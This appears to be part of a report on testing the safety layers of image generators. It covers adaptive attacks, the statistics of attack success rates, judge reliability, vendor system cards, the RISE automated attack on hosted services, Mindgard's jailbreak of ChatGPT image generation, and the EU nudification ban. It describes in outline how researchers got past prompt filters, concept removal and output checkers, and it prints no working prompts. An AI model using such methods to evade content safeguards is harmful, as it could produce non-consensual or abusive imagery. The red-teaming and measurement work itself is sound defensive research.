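Ordinary prompts show what most users will encounter, and a test without them would miss unsafe images that appear when nobody asks for them. Testers use adversarial prompts to see what happens when someone tries to get past the safeguards.

Borderline prompts are easy to forget. On PixArt-alpha, 21% of explicit pornography prompts worked, but 60% of borderline ones did. A test with only explicit prompts would have understated the success rate of suggestive prompts by a factor of about three. The written policy is also hardest to apply to borderline prompts, so it helps to have two people label the same hundred images and settle their disagreements before the test begins.

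### Repeat the test with an adaptive attack

Published prompts are fixed, so an authorised team should also attack the complete system and adjust its attempts to what the system returns. Without this step, the test covers only attacks that have already been published. The team should agree on the number of requests in advance and report it. It should also keep some prompts aside for the final measurement, because an attack may work only on the prompts used to develop it. Making sexual images of children is illegal in most countries even for a test, so the team needs legal advice on that category before anyone starts.

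The team's access should match the expected attacker's. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with various methods and tried seven attacks on each. Against AdvUnlearn, the attacks that searched for other prompts succeeded at most 2% of the time. Pham and colleagues' attack, which learns a new token vector, succeeded 44% of the time, and one that uses no text succeeded 68% of the time. The last two figures matter a great deal to anyone who plans to release the weights, but the operator of a hosted model can mostly disregard them.

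### What nine successes in 95 can tell

Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, ESD and Stable Diffusion's checker together let through 9 unsafe images from 95 prompts, or 9.47%. Another 95 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. For a measured share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

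With $p = 9/95$, the interval runs from about 5% to 17%. A rival system that let through 6% or 14% in a test of the same size might be no better or worse. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either way would take about 820 prompts. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility of a better attack or a mistaken judge.

Generating more images from the same prompts helps less than it seems to. For its human evaluation, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used 100 prompts with 20 seeds each, which gives 2,000 images per method. Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, though. If the correlation between two such images is $\rho$ and each prompt has $m$ images, then $N$ images are worth about

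$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented $\rho$ of 0.2, the 2,000 images are worth about 417. The extra seeds are still valuable, because they show how often a user who repeats the same prompt will eventually get through.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. For ESD with the checker, where $p$ is 9.47%, the chance is about 63% after ten attempts. For ESD without it, where $p$ is 35.79%, the chance is about 99%. Adding the checker therefore reduces the chance of success by almost three quarters for a single attempt, but by only about a third over ten attempts.

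Real attempts aren't independent. In the extreme case, 9.47% of prompts would always work and the rest never would, so repeating the same prompt would gain nothing. Results from switching to a new prompt are closer to the formula. In the Ring-A-Bell experiment, 22.1% of the original prompts succeeded in at least one of three rewritten versions, compared with the 25.8% the formula predicts for equally strong versions.

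Account limits help because a failed attempt often triggers a block that the service can count. Under this attack, ESD produced 34 unsafe images, of which the checker blocked 25 and missed 9. If the service suspends an account after its first blocked image, the attacker succeeds only when the checker misses the first unsafe image, which has a probability of $9/34$, or 26%. If suspension comes after the third block, the probability of success is $1 - (25/34)^3$, or about 60%. Without any limit, it approaches 100% as the attacker keeps trying.

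These figures assume independent attempts and one account per attacker, so monitoring also has to link accounts that belong to the same person. The limit must also avoid suspending honest users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who makes only harmless images will have three blocked in every 300 on average. A sensible rule would count blocks within a short period and have a person review the account before it is suspended.

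### What harmless users pay

If a test leaves out harmless requests, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The tester should send harmless requests through the complete system, since each layer adds its own errors.

Suppose the prompt filter refuses 2% of harmless prompts, the removal method visibly degrades 5% of the images, and the checker blocks 1% of them. Here is what happens to a million harmless requests, if the errors are independent:

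| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Prompt wrongly refused | 20,000 |
| Image wrongly blocked | 9,800 |
| Image delivered but degraded | 48,510 |
| No problem | 921,690 |

Nearly 8% of requests go wrong, although no single layer fails more than 5% of the time. Someone who makes 20 requests has about an 80% chance of at least one problem ($1 - 0.92169^{20}$). The largest problem, degraded images, is also the one the operator is least likely to notice, because it leaves no refusal in the logs. The tester has to compare images from the protected and unprotected models to find it.

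The errors won't be spread evenly across users. A shop that sells swimwear might have a third of its images blocked while most other users have none blocked, so testing a few such groups separately is worthwhile.

Some users ask for something acceptable and something unacceptable in the same prompt, often without realising it. Ren and colleagues measured what happens to the acceptable part. In their example, a prompt asked for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, and one method removed the fireworks along with Iron Man. To score an image, they take the unwanted concept out of the prompt and use CLIP to compare the remaining text with the image. In a check with 50 pairs of images and 15 people, this score agreed with human preferences 87% of the time. Every removal method they tested did worse on the acceptable part of mixed prompts than on entirely harmless prompts.

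### Who judges the images

An automatic judge makes two kinds of mistake, and they distort a low failure rate more than a high one. Let $u$ be the true share of unsafe images, $r$ the judge's detection rate and $f$ its false positive rate. The judge flags a share $q = ru + f(1-u)$, so

$$u = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

If a judge with $r = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$ flags 35.79% of the weaker system's images, the true share is about 36%, because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. If it flags 9.47% of the stronger system's images, the true share is only about 5%, so the judge makes that system look almost twice as bad as it is.

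NudeNet sometimes misses nudity and sometimes detects it where there is none. Xiang and colleagues replaced it as their evaluation tool because it often flagged censored or non-explicit images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a manual check of easily recognisable images found both missed and false detections, and concludes that NudeNet may not reliably show whether concept removal has worked.

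A judge's performance also varies by category. Zhang and colleagues tested several judges on generated images that people had labelled as risky, and the table shows the share each one caught:

| Judge | Explicit pornography | Bloody images | Illegal trade | Logos | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 11% | 89% | 21% | 0% | 48% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 98% | 2% | 23% | 0% | 17% |
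| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, told the category | 97% | 92% | 2% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, told what to look for | 95% | 92% | 86% | 95% | 92% |

The last row of the table is the paper's own method. For each prompt, people listed the elements that make the image risky, and the judge only has to confirm that those elements are present. This works well for a test set but not for a live checker, because a new request has no such list. The table covers only risky images, so a judge that flagged everything would score 100%.

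Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues compared four judges with human labels. The classifiers from *Unsafe Diffusion* were right about horror 74% of the time but caught only 16% of the horror images. The published scores imply that about 29% of the test images showed horror, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 71% of the time. Chen and colleagues instead chose a model that answers yes-or-no questions about the picture. It caught 95% of the horror images, but its scores imply that about a quarter of the images it flagged as horror were not.

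A judge that resembles the deployed checker can miss the same unsafe images, which makes the checker look better than it is. Stable Diffusion's checker, Q16, LAION's detector and the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifiers all start from CLIP's encoding of the image. Suppose a model produces 100 unsafe images and the checker misses 20 of them because CLIP represents them poorly. An unrelated judge with a 90% detection rate would find about 18 of the 20. A judge that also uses CLIP might also detect 90 of the 100 images but find only 10 of those 20, so the checker would seem to miss half as many as it does.

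The best remedy is to use an unrelated judge and have people label a sample of the images it flagged and a sample of those it passed. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 delivered images, and people confirm that 240 of them are unsafe. They also check 500 of the 9,700 images it passed and find 5 unsafe, which suggests about 97 unsafe images among those passed. The best estimate of the total is then 337, whereas checking only the flagged images would have given 240.

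Labellers should also be able to mark an image as unrecognisable, so that ruined images don't count as safe. The automatic judge in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* has a separate label for such images. Labelling can be unpleasant, so Zhang and colleagues gave their labellers a ten-minute break after every half hour and let them stop at any time.

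### What three benchmarks measure

Six-CD dates from 2024 and is mainly of historical interest now, but it was unusual in covering six kinds of concept: harm, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. It reports that most I2P prompts rarely produce anything unsafe, so much of the computing time goes into generating harmless images. Its shorter lists contain only prompts that reliably produce unsafe images, 991 for harm and 1,539 for nudity. Results on the full and shortened lists had correlations of about 0.98 across methods.

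Ren and colleagues found broad concepts harder to remove than specific ones. With ESD, 51% of the images from the harm prompts were still judged harmful, compared with 12% for nudity and 2% for celebrities. But they used NudeNet and Q16 both to select the prompts and to judge the results, so the selection would also have included prompts that reliably trigger false alarms. No removal method can be expected to prevent those false alarms, and Q16's tendency to flag too much may therefore explain part of the 51% figure.

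The 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues compares 13 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror. Its main measure is the erasure proportion, the percentage by which a method reduces the number of flagged images. The first column of figures below covers 5,637 prompts from four existing collections, with all three themes removed at once. The next three cover Ring-A-Bell prompts, with ten images per prompt and one theme removed at a time. The last column gives FID on harmless prompts (lower is better).

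| Method | All themes, existing prompts | Nudity, attacked | Violence, attacked | Horror, attacked | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 92% | 94% | 100% | 90% | 33.4 |
| Negative prompt | 72% | 6% | 51% | 37% | 26.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 92% | 100% | 84% | 22.2 |
| MACE | 34% | 92% | 92% | 60% | 51.2 |
| ESD-u | 5% | 44% | 15% | 17% | 17.8 |

ESD-u did badly, at 5%, when given 14 keywords from three themes at once. But when Chen and colleagues used it to remove only nudity, it cut nudity in images generated from I2P prompts by 64% to 72%, depending on the keywords. An operator who needs to remove several categories should therefore test removing them all from a single model, because results for each category alone may not hold when they are combined.

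MACE looks robust under attack, but its high FID suggests that some of the apparent safety comes from ruined images. The erasure proportion also doesn't show how often the original model produced unsafe images. A 90% reduction leaves 9.5% of images unsafe if the original rate was 95%, and 1.5% if it was 15%.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* has the widest coverage, with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories taken from the usage policies of seven platforms and companies. People checked that each prompt really did produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. A prompt counts as a success if either of two images is risky. The table shows the success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind different filters:

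| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody images | Logos | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Word list | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Text classifier | 1% | 26% | 63% | 25% |
| LAION's image detector | 17% | 67% | 74% | 66% |
| Q16 | 83% | 18% | 72% | 51% |
| All four | 0% | 11% | 2% | 9% |

(The paper prints an average of 17% for the text classifier, but its 14 category figures average 25%.)

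Zhang and colleagues conclude that risky prompts are easier to detect than risky images. But their word list had a large advantage because they built it from the benchmark's own prompts, including every politician, brand and cartoon character named in them. When an attack replaced the revealing words with invented ones, the list missed many prompts in several categories. The published results also don't measure how many harmless requests these filters would block, and a filter that rejects every mention of a famous brand would block many.

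None of the three benchmarks includes results for an output checker applied to images from a model with a concept removed. An operator can reuse their prompts and categories but still has to measure the combination.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Which safeguards were running, and were they the same for the original and the protected model?
- How often did the same prompts work on the unprotected model? A failure rate of 5% means little if the original rate was 6%.
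- What counted as unsafe? Look for the categories, the body parts, the detector's version and the threshold.
- What counted as one attempt? One image, the best of three and ten tries per prompt give very different rates.
- How many different prompts were there? If none of 50 succeeded, the true rate could still be about 6%.
- Did the attack adapt to the complete system, and with what access and how many requests?
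- Who judged the images? A judge that uses the same encoder as the checker needs human labels beside it, and unrecognisable images need a label of their own.
- Are there separate results for each category the operator cares about, with all of them protected at once?
- How many harmless requests did the complete system refuse, block or degrade?
- Is the tested model the one in service? A faster version, a new text encoder or a customer's fine-tuning calls for a new test.

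## What deployed services and released models do

Outsiders can rarely test the safety layers of a commercial image generator one at a time, so they depend on the developer's documents to learn which layers exist. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for version 2.6. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) covers FLUX.2, a family of downloadable models that the company also runs as a hosted service. The description of Google's Nano Banana 2 below comes from *RISE* (2026), by Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, outsiders who attacked the model. A dash means the source doesn't cover the point.

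| | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Nano Banana 2 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Classifiers reduce explicit and other harmful material | – | Filters remove nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material |
| Weights | – | Training to avoid prohibited content | Several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress unwanted concepts |
| Prompts and uploads | A language model refuses requests, then a monitor checks all text and images going in | A classifier rejects unsafe prompts | Filters on the hosted service, and filters that others can run |
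| Outputs | The monitor checks each finished image | A moderation step filters finished images | Filters on the hosted service, and filters that others can run |
| Left to the deployer | – | – | Running the filters on downloaded models |

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gives developers two moderation settings for the GPT-Image models, a strict default and a much more permissive one. A company that builds an app on these models can therefore weaken the safeguards without changing the weights.

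### What OpenAI's figures show

The monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a model that takes text and images as input and reasons about the user's intent and OpenAI's policies. It evaluates an uploaded picture together with the prompt. This matters for editing because a holiday photo and a request to change someone's clothes can each look harmless alone.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for Sunburst, and its last column gives the share of unsafe images shown by the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

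| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

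Almost all the protection against sexual images comes from blocking. Most violence prompts instead led to a safe picture. The generator may produce little gore even without blocking, or the violence prompts may have been weaker, but we can't tell which from the card.

The "blocked" column also combines three safeguards: the refusal before generation, the input check and the output check. It still gives a minimum for their combined miss rate. For wrongdoing, the system blocked 10.2% of the prompts and showed an unsafe image for 2.86%. If every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe image, the safeguards missed $2.86/(10.2 + 2.86)$, or about 22%, of the prompts that lead to unsafe images. If some of the blocked prompts would have produced harmless images, the miss rate is higher. The same calculation gives at least 4% for violence and 0.6% for sexual content.

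The samples are small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, so the improvement from 2.07% to 0.52% would be a fall from four unsafe images to one. The perfect score for extremism is consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe images could be almost 8%. OpenAI states that none of the changes it shows in unsafe images is statistically significant. It also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors, and the card doesn't report how many harmless requests the system refuses.

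OpenAI takes extra precautions with images of biological hazards. It applies the safeguards for its "High" biological risk level, although its tests did not show that the model had reached that level. The monitor checks every input and output against a separate policy, and other models and human reviewers later look for patterns of misuse. OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts responsible. The company says the monitor performs about as well as its safeguard for biological text but does not give the numbers.

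### What Black Forest Labs' figures show

Black Forest Labs has less control over what happens to its models, so it puts more of the protection into the weights. It commissioned the company Cinder to attack early, intermediate and final versions of five FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Some prompts asked for forbidden images from text alone, and others included a picture to alter. The tests covered sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and sexual images of children. People labelled the results.

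The fine-tuning against misuse reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%, depending on the model. Few published figures isolate the effect of one layer, but this one does because the earlier versions had already been through the same data filtering. The models differ more than the range suggests, since one kept 23 of every 100 vulnerabilities and another kept 2.

The company also reports that FLUX.2 has less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular downloadable models. It gives the rates relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't work out how often attacks on FLUX.2 succeed. The company publishes no separate figure for data filtering, and says only that ordinary moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities.

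The smaller [klein] models did best, even though they were distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model or to need fewer steps. Ziv and Sharif had found concept removal less effective on models that had been sped up. The difference may be because Black Forest Labs tested its models before, during and after distillation.

A model can do well on these tests and still generate nudity. *InGuard* reported a 30.5% rate of pornographic images for one of these [klein] models, 9B Base. The two results can both be right, because an explicit picture of an invented adult counts as a failure in *InGuard*'s test but not in these. An operator who wants to keep out all nudity should not rely on FLUX.2's lower vulnerability count.

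A deployer's obligations depend on the licence. Black Forest Labs says the licences for its most capable downloadable models forbid unlawful use and require filters. The larger FLUX.2 models have a non-commercial licence, but the two smallest, [klein] 4B and 4B Base, have Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such conditions. Even where a licence requires a filter, anyone running the model can delete the filter. The company's remedy is to ask websites to take down offending services and to ban users it catches.

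It did not measure whether the suppression survives fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make misuse require more skill, data and computing power than it does with other models. That may be true, but harmless fine-tuning alone restored much of the nudity in older protected models, so a company choosing FLUX.2 for customer fine-tuning should test this itself.

### RISE against current services

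RISE, an automated attack from the company White Circle, needs only the access of an ordinary paying customer and learns from the images the service returns. Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed it 2,500 image requests for learning and another 1,500 for using what it had learned. They withheld the successful prompts and informed the companies.

They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three images was explicit. The table shows the results for female nudity. "Judge" is the share according to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the images during the attack, and "people" is the share that human reviewers confirmed.

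| Service | While learning, judge | While learning, people | Afterwards, judge | Afterwards, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, strict setting | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | – | – |

These rates are much lower than those for attacks on Stable Diffusion, and the newest OpenAI model tested did best. But an attacker who needs about 30 prompts per success, with three images per prompt, can still succeed in an afternoon.

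Measured success rates depend as much on the judge as on the attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues had members of their team label about 1,300 images, then compared several automatic judges with those labels. NudeNet, the detector used for most of the results on concept removal, identified 24% of the explicit images from GPT-Image-2, 8% from DALL·E 3 and 5% from Nano Banana 2. Presumably the services' own checkers had already blocked the images that an ordinary detector recognises. Gemini identified between 70% and 91%, but according to the labellers, between a third and almost half of the images it flagged were not explicit.

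RPG-RT, an earlier attack, reportedly succeeded 31% of the time against DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran it, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to NudeNet, but Gemini identified only 3 explicit images in 990. RPG-RT had apparently learned to trigger NudeNet. Three other published attacks produced no confirmed explicit images from DALL·E 3. These were best-effort reproductions, and OpenAI may have strengthened the service since then, but success rates on hosted services now deserve little trust if they were measured with NudeNet alone.

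RISE did better on most other kinds of content. The next table shows its results alongside those from OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the ChatGPT version of GPT-Image-2.

| Category | OpenAI's test, ChatGPT Images 2.0 | RISE, GPT-Image-2 | RISE, Nano Banana 2 | RISE, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (all sexual content in OpenAI's test) | 2.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Graphic violence | 1.9% | 19.1% | 20.9% | 5.4% |
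| Self-harm | 1.5% | 11.2% | 47.0% | 0.9% |
| Hate | 0.4% | 31.0% | 21.3% | 32.9% |
| Suicide | – | 7.4% | 9.0% | 10.1% |

OpenAI's figure and the outside figure are close for nudity but differ by a factor of ten for violence. RISE had three tries per prompt, which explains some of the gap. If the tries were independent, 19.1% per prompt would correspond to 6.8% per image, still more than three times OpenAI's figure. The rest may come from comparing a fixed list of prompts with an attack that learns, or from different definitions of violence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card also describes checks on prompts, uploads and finished images in ChatGPT, and the programming interface may lack some of these safeguards.

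The figures for categories other than nudity are also less reliable. For all but one of them, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the judge's success rate by the share of flagged images that people confirmed in a sample. On Nano Banana 2, this cut the rate for violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. Their labellers often disagreed about these categories, for instance about whether a red liquid was blood. Agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity but only 0.24 to 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only one person labelled the sample for hate and suicide on the two newer models.

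The attack used a different language model to write the prompts for violence and self-harm, after the usual one had found too few violations. The low rates for these categories on DALL·E 3 are therefore not a reason to prefer the older model.

### The Mindgard report

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported that simple requests could make the public version of ChatGPT produce images of sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes. The researchers also warned that people could use the weakness to make sexual deepfakes of real people, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

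Mindgard had told OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the change. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it. The company said it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt", and pointed to its several layers of protection and human reviewers. MyJoyOnline reports that OpenAI also continued to add measures that discourage the model from making images in response to such prompts.

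These responses deal with the request, but the output check should block a graphic picture whatever the request was. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain why the check let these images through, and blocking one type of prompt would not fix the check for other prompts.

In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same approach worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. The two companies build their safeguards separately, but evidently both had a gap in the same place. A report like Mindgard's proves that a failure is possible, but knowing how likely it is also requires a count of failed attempts. Mindgard's report complements RISE, which measured rates, but only for categories it had defined beforehand.

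### Why outside tests can't locate the failure

When a service with several safeguards delivers an unsafe image, every layer has failed on that request. An outsider knows this much and little more. Let $a$ be the share of attack prompts that the prompt filter accepts, $u$ the share of accepted prompts for which the model draws an unsafe image, and $m$ the share of those images that the output checker misses. The share of prompts that succeed is

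$$d = a \times u \times m$$

An outside test measures only $d$. Suppose $d$ is 3%. One service might accept 30% of the prompts, draw an unsafe image for half of those, and have a checker that misses 20% of the unsafe images, since $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.03$. Another might accept every prompt and draw an unsafe image for only 3% of them, but have a checker that misses every unsafe image. The second operator urgently needs a new checker but couldn't learn that from the test.

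Failed attacks are just as hard to interpret. A refusal may come from the check on the prompt or the check on the image, and a harmless picture may come from a well-trained model or a badly chosen prompt.

Researchers can measure each layer's effect separately only in a system they control. Kharlapenko and colleagues built one from a FLUX.2 [klein] model, with OpenAI's moderation tool checking prompts and images. With a lenient threshold of 0.85 for sexual images, one earlier attack produced explicit images 13% of the time and another 8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 without changing the generator reduced both rates to zero, so the stricter checker was what stopped these weaker attacks. RISE still succeeded with about 3% of prompts at the strict setting, according to the automatic judge, though in smaller test runs. A threshold that low probably also blocks many harmless images, such as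 photos of people at the beach.

### What the EU ban requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the Act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

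It reaches well beyond apps made for the purpose. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the wording, which sets two alternative tests for a provider, the company that puts a system on the market. A system is banned if making such images is its intended purpose. It is also banned if both of these are true:

- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.
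- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards that reliably prevent such images, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once someone has observed or reported it.

So the law requires safety measures, at least from providers of general image generators that could otherwise make these images. It doesn't prescribe a checker, concept removal or any other method, and it sets no maximum failure rate. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. Deployers, who use a system that someone else provides, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

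In practice, the ban's conditions are easier to meet for a hosted service than for a released model, although its wording does not explicitly distinguish the two. The operator of a hosted service who receives a report like Mindgard's can change the prompt filter or the checker the same day. Black Forest Labs itself points out that nobody can fully withdraw a released model once someone finds a vulnerability in it.

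Much also depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting the line of code that runs a checker hardly seems significant. If regulators agree, a company that releases weights can't rely on a checker it ships with them, and needs data filtering or weight editing whose effects last in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it modifies the model, but thousands of hobbyists do it with ordinary tools, and it can accidentally weaken concept removal. It is also debatable whether a licence that requires filters is one of the "other safeguards", and when a bare file of weights is an "AI system". The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

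The definition of the banned images also affects the choice of safeguard. A nudity checker that receives only the finished picture can't determine whether the person is real or consented. Cinder's labellers had to consider the prompt, the uploaded picture and general knowledge to decide whether someone was identifiable. For images of adults, the ban also exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the sexual activity shown, so applying it requires comparing the picture before and after the edit. An operator who forbids all nudity can avoid these questions but will get more false alarms. An operator who allows adult content needs a checker that receives the upload, the prompt and the result together, and a separate way to establish consent, because no classifier can do that.
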